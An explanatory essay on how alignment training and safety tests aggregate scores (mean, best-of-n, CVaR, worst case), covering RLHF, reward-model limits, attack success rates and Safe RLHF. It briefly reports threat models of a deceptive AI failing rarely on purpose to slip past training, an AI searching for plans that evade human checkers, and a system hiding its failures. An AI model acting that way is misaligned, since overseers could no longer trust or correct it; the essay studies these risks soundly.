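# Mean, maximum or minimum: which statistic alignment procedures optimize, and which one safety depends on

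## What do mean, maximum and minimum refer to when a model is trained or tested?

A large language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable fragment, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. So the same prompt can give a harmless answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next.

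Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Training and testing both rely on numerical scores of how good or how harmful each answer is. A model in wide use produces millions of answers, so anyone who wants to improve it or compare it with another model has to reduce those scores to a single figure. That figure may be the average, the best score, the worst score or something in between.

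### Prompts and samples

Scores vary mainly because people send different prompts and because the model can answer the same prompt differently when it runs again. They can also vary with the person or program that judges the answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls the first two sources the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. It points out that most safety tests explore the distribution of inputs but draw only one or a few answers per prompt.

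*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides notation that separates the sampling axis from the prompt axis. For a prompt x and a behavior, such as giving usable instructions for making chlorine gas, the elicitation probability p(x) is the probability that one sampled answer to x shows that behavior. It summarizes the sampling axis for a single prompt. The prompt axis is how p(x) varies across the prompts that users send.

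A "maximum" failure rate can be taken over samples or over prompts, and the two can rank models in opposite order. Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and never to the others, while a second gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to every prompt. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. If each prompt is tried 100 times and any harmful answer counts as a failure, the first model still fails on 1% of prompts, but the second fails on about 63% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The first model is far worse on the maximum over prompts, which Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk, because its most dangerous prompt elicits a harmful answer with probability 1, compared with 0.01 for the second model.

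Real models vary along both axes. On the sampling axis, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a test with one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. For harmful prompts that a model complied with at least once, the median expected number of tries before it complied was two.

To measure the effect of prompt wording, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in some other wording. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Repeating the original wording five times exposed no new failures in the two models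 checked this way. But all the tests ran at temperature 0, which suppresses most of the sampling variation, so this result does not contradict the previous one. At the temperatures people ordinarily use, wording and sampling both add variation.

### Five statistics

Write Z for the score of one answer, with higher scores better. The expected value, or mean, weights each possible score by its probability:

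$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=\sum_z z\,P(Z=z)$$

The mean is the value that the average score approaches as more answers are sampled. A terrible score with a tiny probability lowers it only slightly, and good scores on other answers can offset that drop.

The expected maximum of n draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)]$$

or, in words, the average result of sampling n answers and keeping the best one. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train models directly on this quantity, writing k for the number of draws. When an answer can only pass or fail, it turns into pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

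The minimum is the lowest score that can occur at all:

$$\min\{z : P(Z=z)>0\}$$

When the minimum is taken over a language model's possible answers, this definition is nearly useless. Ordinary sampling gives every possible text a probability above zero, so every model has the same minimum, the worst conceivable answer. A usable worst case needs a stated, finite set, such as 500 specific prompts or n samples. One example is the expected minimum of n draws, E[min(Z₁, …, Zₙ)]. Its pass/fail version is pᵏ, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which evaluators write as pass^k. Testers see only the minimum of the samples they drew. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a perfect record gives an estimated standard error of zero but does not establish that the true success rate is one.

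Between the mean and the minimum lie two statistics that came to this field from finance. The quantile at level α is

$$q_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}$$

so the 1% quantile is the score that marks off roughly the worst 1% of answers. Bankers know it as value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that it is only a threshold: two portfolios can share the same value at risk while one of them has far heavier losses beyond it.

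Their remedy was to average everything in the bad tail. Most machine-learning papers call the result conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du$$

CVaR at 1% is the average score within the worst 1% of cases. (Acerbi and Tasche count losses as positive, so their version has the opposite sign.) CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α shrinks toward zero.

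### The procedures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to align a language model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on high-quality examples. People then compare several of its answers to the same prompt, and the developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In the last stage, the developers train the first model, now called the policy, to raise its expected score over prompts and sampled answers, minus a penalty for moving away from where it started. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people want, and can differ from it.

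Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The software samples n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The maximum here is over the n answers to each prompt.

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, does the searching. For example, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been fine-tuned only to be helpful, to write queries that might draw out instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They sampled 100,000 queries for each substance. Such a search aims to find an extreme along the prompt axis, but no finite search can guarantee that it has found the worst prompt.

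The usual score for the exercise is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this name covers quite different quantities. It reexamines a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2, in which the first scored 0.89 and the second 0.31. The first attack drew 392 answers per request and succeeded if the most harmful-looking one was in fact harmful, while the second drew only one answer per request. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once, so the two rates are weak evidence about which attack is better. Writing ASR@N, where N is the number of tries, at least makes the difference visible.

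### Policies A and B

To compare the statistics, suppose policy A scores 1 with probability 0.999 and −100 with probability 0.001, while policy B always scores 0.8. A's answers are nearly always slightly better than B's, but about one in a thousand is disastrous.

| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.899 | 0.8 | A |
| Expected best of 10 | about 1 | 0.8 | A |
| 1% quantile | 1 | 0.8 | A |
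| CVaR at 1% | −9.1 | 0.8 | B |
| Expected worst of 10 | about 0 | 0.8 | B |
| Minimum | −100 | 0.8 | B |
| Chance of a disaster in 1,000 answers | about 63% | 0 | B |

The mean of A is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899. Best-of-10 gives A a higher expected score, because it selects a disaster only if all ten draws are disasters. This assumes that selection uses the true score, whereas a reward model provides only an estimate. The 1% quantile of A is 1 and doesn't reflect the disasters at all, because they make up only the bottom 0.1% of the distribution.

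CVaR at 1% does reflect them. Of the worst 1% of A's answers, a tenth score −100 and nine tenths score 1, which averages to −9.1. The choice of α matters much less here than the exact definition of CVaR. A overtakes B only when α passes about 50%, at which point the "tail" includes half of all answers. Liu and colleagues, like many others, first define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. For policy A the 1% quantile is 1 and every outcome is at or below 1, so this formula gives 0.899, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche warned about this problem in 2001. It arises when a single score has nonzero probability, as pass/fail grades always do. The formula that Liu and colleagues optimize avoids the problem and gives −9.1.

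The last row of the table depends on how much people use the model. The probability that A fails at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 1,000 answers, but 1% over ten. A tester who samples 100 answers from A will see only perfect scores about nine times in ten. In those cases, A's estimated chance of a disaster is zero, the same as B's, and A beats B on every other statistic in the table, including the minimum.

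### Reversals in published tests

The same kind of reversal appears in evaluations of real models. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and gave each model three tries per task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed the largest share of tasks on all three tries.

Close rankings can flip by chance. *False Floors* (2026) calculated what would happen if each attack's true success rate were the same for every model, so that all observed differences came from sampling noise. With 16 attacks and 139 trials per attack, 99.2% of model pairs would still swap places on at least one attack. A change of leader between two columns of a results table is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models unless the gaps are wide.

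In other tests the gaps are wide. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, with 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 57.37%, which is a tie given the margins of error. Yet GPT-6 Astra completed 46.89% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, and Kimi-K3 only 17.60%. Kimi-K3 had the highest share of tasks with at least one success, at 93.89%. A company therefore has good reason to pick Kimi-K3 if it can check each result and throw away the bad ones, but not if it lets the agent issue refunds unsupervised.

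The same thing happens when the score measures harm. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to several models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. With one answer per query at temperature 0, these two models each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 answers per query at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama had looked safer for much of the sampling, and the order changed only after about 1,000 answers per query, so which model is safer depends on how many answers per query go into the statistic. This pattern would be expected if Llama's harmful answers are rarer on any given query but spread over more queries.

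## When is a good average enough for safety, and when does the worst case decide?

An AI system that sorts email can make a few mistakes a day without much harm, because people notice them and the developers can retrain the system. A system that controls a power grid might cause a blackout with its first mistake. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this difference to divide the alignment problem in two.

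In Christiano's terms, a situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much. Safety then depends on the system's average behavior over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is high-stakes if a few decisions can do irreversible damage. In an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, then at the safety lab Redwood Research, explains this division as two parts of the problem. One part is to judge a system's actions correctly, so that training rewards the right ones. The other is to build a system that acts correctly every time, or almost every time, since a highly capable one could probably cause a catastrophe in a small number of actions.

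A good average is enough in a low-stakes setting because retraining repairs mistakes before they cause much total harm. When people start sending a new kind of request, the system may handle it badly until the developers score those answers and retrain it. The developers don't have to foresee which requests the system will handle badly. In a high-stakes setting, the damage may be complete before the next round of training.

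### How the total loss grows

Christiano also formalized the idea. Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the total value people can expect if the system gives output y at step t and behaves like an aligned model from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to this value. Let k be the retraining delay, meaning that developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it decides at step t + k.

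Write y_t for the system's actual output and y*_t for the output of an aligned model. Because U_t assumes aligned behavior after step t, the value left after the actual output at one step equals the value of the aligned output at the next. The total loss against an aligned model, which learning theorists call regret, therefore splits into one term per decision:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big]$$

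No term exceeds ρ, so the regret can't exceed ρT. A system that learns should do better than that. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes many small corrections to a model. When the training problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms), mathematicians can prove that its regret grows only with the square root of T. Christiano's low-stakes goal is a regret of order

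$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument that a similar bound should hold, and no proof.

Suppose, for example, that one decision can do at most $10 of damage, the delay is 100 decisions, and an aligned decision is worth $5. Over a million decisions, the bound on the loss is $1 million out of a possible $5 million. Over 100 million decisions, it is $10 million out of a possible $500 million, so the bound per decision falls from $1 to 10 cents.

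If one decision can instead do $1 billion of damage, the bound allows a loss of $100 trillion over a million decisions, from a system whose work is worth $5 million. The inequality may still be true, but it rules nothing out. One mistake costs 200 times the value of all the system's work, and improving the average later doesn't recover the money. The bound is useful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

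Developers can lower ρ by restricting what a system is able to do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside a datacenter with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent sends out something like a research paper and the developers reset the datacenter. The safety argument depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance of sabotage is 63% if one bad action is enough, but about one in ten million if it takes ten.

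Buhl and colleagues also adjust the bound for imperfect training. If the system still gets a fraction ε′ of cases wrong after training has succeeded, the regret is of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The added term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so the average loss per decision never falls below about ρε′.

Christiano himself cautions that a low-stakes world can still end in disaster. He imagines a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can get worse in steps too small for anyone to recognize. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes law enforcement that drives down complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. The average score rises the whole time. Retraining doesn't help, because the people or programs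 doing the scoring make the same mistake every round. When stakes are low, the average is the right statistic only if the scores measure what people actually want.

### Conditions that shift attention to the extreme

An average over test cases is a good guide to total harm when later gains can offset losses, mistakes are independent, and each kind of case comes up in use about as often as in the test. At least five conditions make the average a less reliable guide.

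Irreversible harm removes the possibility of making up for a mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal in online learning, where a system learns as it acts, permits any number of costly mistakes as long as the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. They replace the sum of scores with a product. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, then the chance of getting through all T steps is

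$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

An agent with a 99.9% chance at every step has an excellent average, but only a 0.7% chance of getting through 5,000 steps.

Under this stricter goal, learning by trial and error cannot work, because any untried action might be fatal. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can succeed if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and if actions that are safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar.

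When a model is used heavily enough, even very rare failures happen many times. If a failure has a probability of one in ten million, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears in a million test answers, but it will happen around 100 times in a billion uses. Ziegler worries that a deceptive model could exploit this by failing at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough for a failure to happen at some point after release.

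Attackers matter because they choose their inputs deliberately. If one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer, ordinary users get harmful answers 0.01% of the time, while an attacker who has found such a prompt gets one every time they use it.

Selection among outputs has a similar effect, even when nobody intends harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the scoring program wrongly rates as excellent. A user who gets a single random answer sees the flaw 0.1% of the time, while a user who gets the top-scoring answer out of 100 sees it 9.5% of the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) covers a much more extreme case. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximizes an imperfect measure of good outcomes ends in catastrophe, although random or simple behavior would be safe. In the paper's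 informal example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to reach it.

The last condition is that copies of a model share their weaknesses. Suppose each of a million copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so that an average of 10,000 fail per day. If the failures are independent, the number is close to 10,000 every day, and other systems can be ready to cover for them. If the failures have a common cause, the average is the same, but all million copies fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. Shared weaknesses could also undermine the sabotage calculation above, because copies of one model might make matching errors without communicating. Buhl and colleagues list this as a possible flaw in their argument.

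### The case for assuming the worst

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) tries to separate the different reasons researchers have for planning for the worst case. The strongest is that something may be optimizing against you. If ten smart people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will be looking for plans that would be devastating and still get past them, so it doesn't help that only a tiny share of possible plans are like that. Blocking most but not all of the AI's options therefore achieves little.

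A different reason for concern is that most of the options may be bad. Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce a misaligned model simply because there are more ways to be misaligned than aligned. Shlegeris accepts that this could make a bad outcome likely, but the argument depends on how common misaligned models are, because gradient descent doesn't select for harm. If half of the models it might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, and a dangerous model that training never produces does no damage. Shlegeris says he wrote the post because he noticed that he had been confusing these two arguments.

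Shlegeris's other reasons concern how to spend effort. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that is secure under this assumption also works in easier conditions. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely may still work on unusually bad scenarios, because extra progress changes the outcome most where the odds are near even. A plan can also fail if any one of many unlikely threats occurs. A hundred independent threats with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance that at least one happens, so it makes sense to remove them one by one. Shlegeris also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

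Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris also credits, suggests asking separately when things will go badly and when it is best to work on the scenarios where they do. Only an answer to the first question can show that the worst case decides whether a system is safe. Of Shlegeris's reasons, only the presence of an optimizer working against safety shows this. When the danger comes from most of the available options being bad, safety depends on how common the bad ones are.

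### The case for expected utility

Decision theory offers a serious objection to all this, which is that worst cases need no separate rule. Expected utility is the mean value of the possible outcomes, and it already counts a disaster at its full severity. Policy A, despite its one-in-a-thousand score of −100, has a higher mean than policy B, which always scores 0.8. On this view, anyone who still prefers B probably thinks that −100 understates the disaster, and the remedy is to correct the number. If the disaster scores below −199, B has the higher mean. If it scores −1,000,000, the mean of A is about −999.

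This is hard to fault as an account of how to choose. Even the product that Plaut and colleagues maximize is an expected utility. If a whole history scores 1 when it contains no catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the product is the mean of that score. Irreversibility only requires averaging over whole histories instead of single steps.

But the averages that developers optimize and publish are not expected utilities. Learned rewards rarely give a disaster a penalty close to the harm it does. Even with the right penalty, a sample usually misses the event that dominates the mean. If the penalty is a million, a test of 100 answers from policy A will still usually show a perfect average. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training, too, can raise average performance without controlling the probability of rare harmful events. The average may also give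 prompts the wrong weights, since the prompts that ordinary users send reveal little about what an attacker will send.

Correcting the size of the loss also makes the choice of policy depend heavily on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows well. Suppose the disaster means a loss of a million and has a probability of either one in a million or one in 100 million. Policy A has a mean of about 0 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so B has the higher mean in the first case and A in the second. Even someone maximizing expected utility therefore has to study the tail.

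### The trouble with a literal minimum

The other objection to worst-case reasoning is that nobody can use it as stated. The minimum over all answers is the same for every model, and no finite test can be sure of finding the worst prompt. Even if a tester could measure the minimum, a useless system would score well on it. Ziegler gives the example of a safety filter that labels every text unsafe, which lets nothing harmful through but also stops the system from producing anything. His team therefore also measured the quality of the text that passed their filter.

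In the comments on Shlegeris's post, one reader argues that the solution with the best worst case will usually be unacceptably bad. In machine learning it is often impossible to do well under every conceivable condition, because in some conditions the past is no guide to the future. Another commenter replies that low regret in the worst case is still a sensible goal. Regret measures how far a system falls short of the best that was achievable in the same conditions, so a model that refuses everything has high regret on every harmless request. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore doesn't favor useless caution, but the worst conditions are still just as hard to find.

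A second paper by the same three researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), rejects the literal worst case on other grounds. That is the result a capable and malicious system would achieve, whereas most alignment researchers fear a system that pursues some unrelated goal and does harm along the way. The paper measures harm between two reference points. The baseline value, V^∅, is what people can expect if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value, V^⊥, is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their wishes. In the building game Minecraft, the baseline is a player's city that keeps improving, and a world of random blocks has roughly the orthogonal value. The worst case is a city designed around the player's phobias. An expected result V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

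$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

so η is the share of the gap that the system destroys. In the paper's toy example, where the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, any result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic at η = 0.5.

This gives a reasonable scale for how bad an outcome is, but V is a mean. In the toy example, a system that raised the value to 8.8 in 99% of cases and destroyed everything in the remaining 1% would average 8.7, which is above the baseline, so it would count as beneficial under the definition. To rule out such a system, a safety standard must also limit the probability of the bad outcome.

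Commercial aircraft are designed to keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. This target limits the risk of the worst outcomes, rather than setting an average level of performance or promising that nothing will ever go wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that AI can't simply adopt the number, because it lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make such a number meaningful. Navaie does conclude from aviation that the evidence for a safety claim should become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. This is demanding for widely used systems. If failures are independent, keeping the chance of any disaster in a billion uses below 1% requires a probability of disaster below about one in 100 billion per use.

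## What does RLHF maximize, and why do rare disasters weigh so little in it?

Because RLHF maximizes a mean, it could in principle train a model to avoid even very rare disasters. Whether it does depends on how low the reward model scores them and whether they occur during training.

### The objective and its optimum

The last stage of RLHF begins with a starting policy, π_ref, which is usually the model after fine-tuning on good examples. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score of answer y to prompt x. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this stage as finding the policy π that maximizes

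$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here D is the distribution of training prompts, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π shifts toward answers that π_ref rarely gives. The number β sets how heavily that shift is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it keeps the answers varied.

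The best possible policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Ideal RLHF therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in two lines. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that r equals β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, and for each prompt

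$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that control theorists found the same formula first and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

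The maximum value, β log Z(x), is a kind of soft maximum. It approaches the highest reward that any answer gets as β shrinks toward zero, and the average reward of the starting policy as β grows. RLHF maximizes an average, but as the penalty weakens, the policy comes closer to always giving the answer that the reward model scores highest, and with no penalty it gives only that answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that giving only one answer would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because people want a model that can give several.

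Under this formula, the probability of a bad answer shrinks but never reaches zero, because the starting policy gives every text some probability and an exponential is always positive. Suppose training starts from policy A, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring −100 instead of 1. With β = 10, ideal training multiplies the odds of a disaster by e^(−101/10), or about 0.00004. The rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 24 million, or about 40 disasters in a billion answers.

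Korbak and colleagues contrast this with an absolute rule, such as never using a curse word. The target policy gives probability zero to every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. No finite reward can produce that policy when β is above zero.

A policy that reached this optimum would still avoid disasters fairly well, because a disaster's probability falls exponentially as its score drops. Real training does much worse, partly because the scores lose most of the information about how severe each disaster is.

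### What comparisons leave out

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that an expected reward can represent a developer's preferences among models exactly when those preferences satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory. But this requires the correct reward values, which RLHF has to infer from people's choices between pairs of answers.

Most reward models do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

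$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. So the reward model estimates how much better an answer is from how consistently people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that consistency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same size.

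Large gaps are nearly impossible to measure from such data. The gap between policy A's normal answers and its disasters is 101, so by the formula people would prefer the disaster about once in 10⁴⁴ comparisons. Even if a million people all chose the normal answer, a gap of 20 would explain the result about as well as a gap of 101, and real datasets typically have only one comparison for each pair. Training also does less to widen a gap as it grows, because its effect on the gap is proportional to the predicted chance of the opposite choice, which is about one in 22,000 at a gap of 10.

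A reward model can still learn some information about severity. Differences in reward add up, so a chain of close comparisons between two answers can teach the model that one is far below the other. But the total difference depends on how reliably people can tell neighboring answers in the chain apart, not on how much harm the worst one does.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can solve this problem with comparisons alone. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but the first cares more about a medical prompt and the second about a question of style. If one model is better on the medical prompt and another on the style prompt, the developers want different models. Their comparison data are identical, so an algorithm that sees only those data must choose the same model for both and disappoint one of them. The proof concerns a single developer's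 preferences, so the problem would remain even if all labelers agreed.

Such conflicts between prompts are common because a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during one training run with direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Without data on severity, nothing ensures that those examples are the unimportant ones.

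One proposed remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. In one experiment, labelers also said which model they preferred overall from a pair that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons.

This is good evidence that comparisons lose useful information, but we can learn little from it about disasters. The answers came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and the worse answer in the paper's example of a high payment was only a spreadsheet error message. A person's budget also limits what they would pay, whereas the harm to other people may be far larger.

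### Clipping, rescaling and unsampled failures

Even if a reward model learns that an answer is disastrous, later steps can remove much of that information. Developers often clip rewards, replacing any score outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, because extreme scores make training unstable. The table shows how the score given to policy A's disaster changes the policy's mean score and the result of ideal training with β = 10. Policy B always scores 0.8.

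| Score of the disaster | Mean of A | Higher mean | Disasters after ideal training from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −300 | 0.699 | B | about 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| −100 | 0.899 | A | about 1 in 24 million |
| −5 (clipped) | 0.994 | A | about 1 in 1,800 |

If a disaster scores −300, maximizing the mean score rules out A. If clipping raises that score to −5, A looks almost perfect, and even ideal training cuts the disaster rate by slightly less than half.

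Rescaling can have a similar effect. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt, which is harmless because it preserves the gaps between answers. Dividing by the spread of the scores changes those gaps. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If nine answers out of ten score 1 and the tenth is a disaster, the disaster's rescaled score is −3, whether its original score was −10 or −1,000,000.

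All this assumes that the disaster appears in the training samples. The true gradient of the expected reward, meaning the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters θ, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The right-hand side includes every possible answer in proportion to its probability. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, so the software estimates it from sampled answers. If a failure happens once in a million answers, a run of 100,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of including it. In the other 90% of runs, the failure contributes nothing to the estimate, however bad it is. When it does appear, it makes up at least one in 100,000 samples, or at least ten times its true share. The estimate is right on average over many training runs, but a developer usually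 releases the model from only one.

A failure that never appears in training can still become rarer, because networks generalize. A model that learns to refuse ordinary requests for bomb instructions will probably refuse many unusual versions too. But training provides no direct evidence about how the model responds to the unusual versions, so it cannot correct those responses if the generalization fails.

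The reward model has the same difficulty with rare prompts. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, Gaikwad (2025) considers a learner who gets feedback on n randomly drawn prompts. Two possible versions of what people want differ only on a rare share α of the prompts. In the worse of the two cases, the learner's expected loss is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}$$

where γ is the average value at stake and κ measures how informative each relevant comparison is. With α at one in a million and n at 100,000, nα is only 0.1. Unless each relevant comparison is very informative, the bound stays close to γ/4, its value with no feedback at all.

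Fewer comparisons are needed if something can flag the rare prompts. Suppose that on those prompts people choose the better answer 75% of the time in one version and 25% in the other. About 19 comparisons on flagged prompts are then enough to reduce the loss to a tenth of γ. Finding 19 such prompts in ordinary traffic would still require screening about 19 million prompts.

### Safe RLHF and its average constraint

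One response is to score helpfulness and harm separately instead of combining them in a single score. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), labelers judged each on its own. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* trains a reward model, R, on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model, C, on the harmlessness judgments. C is also trained on labels that mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. A positive cost means an answer is unsafe, and a negative cost means it is safe.

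Dai and colleagues begin with a strict goal, which is to maximize expected reward while keeping C at or below zero for every answer the policy can give. They then replace it, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible answers are safe. The goal they actually use is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

where d is an adjustable safety margin. To enforce the limit, the training subtracts λ times the average cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under.

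The method worked well on average. Dai and colleagues applied it three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, adding red-teaming prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Seven versions trained with a fixed weight on harm balanced helpfulness and safety less well. But the final model still gave a harmful answer to about one in 41 of the evaluation prompts, which the researchers had chosen mainly to test safety.

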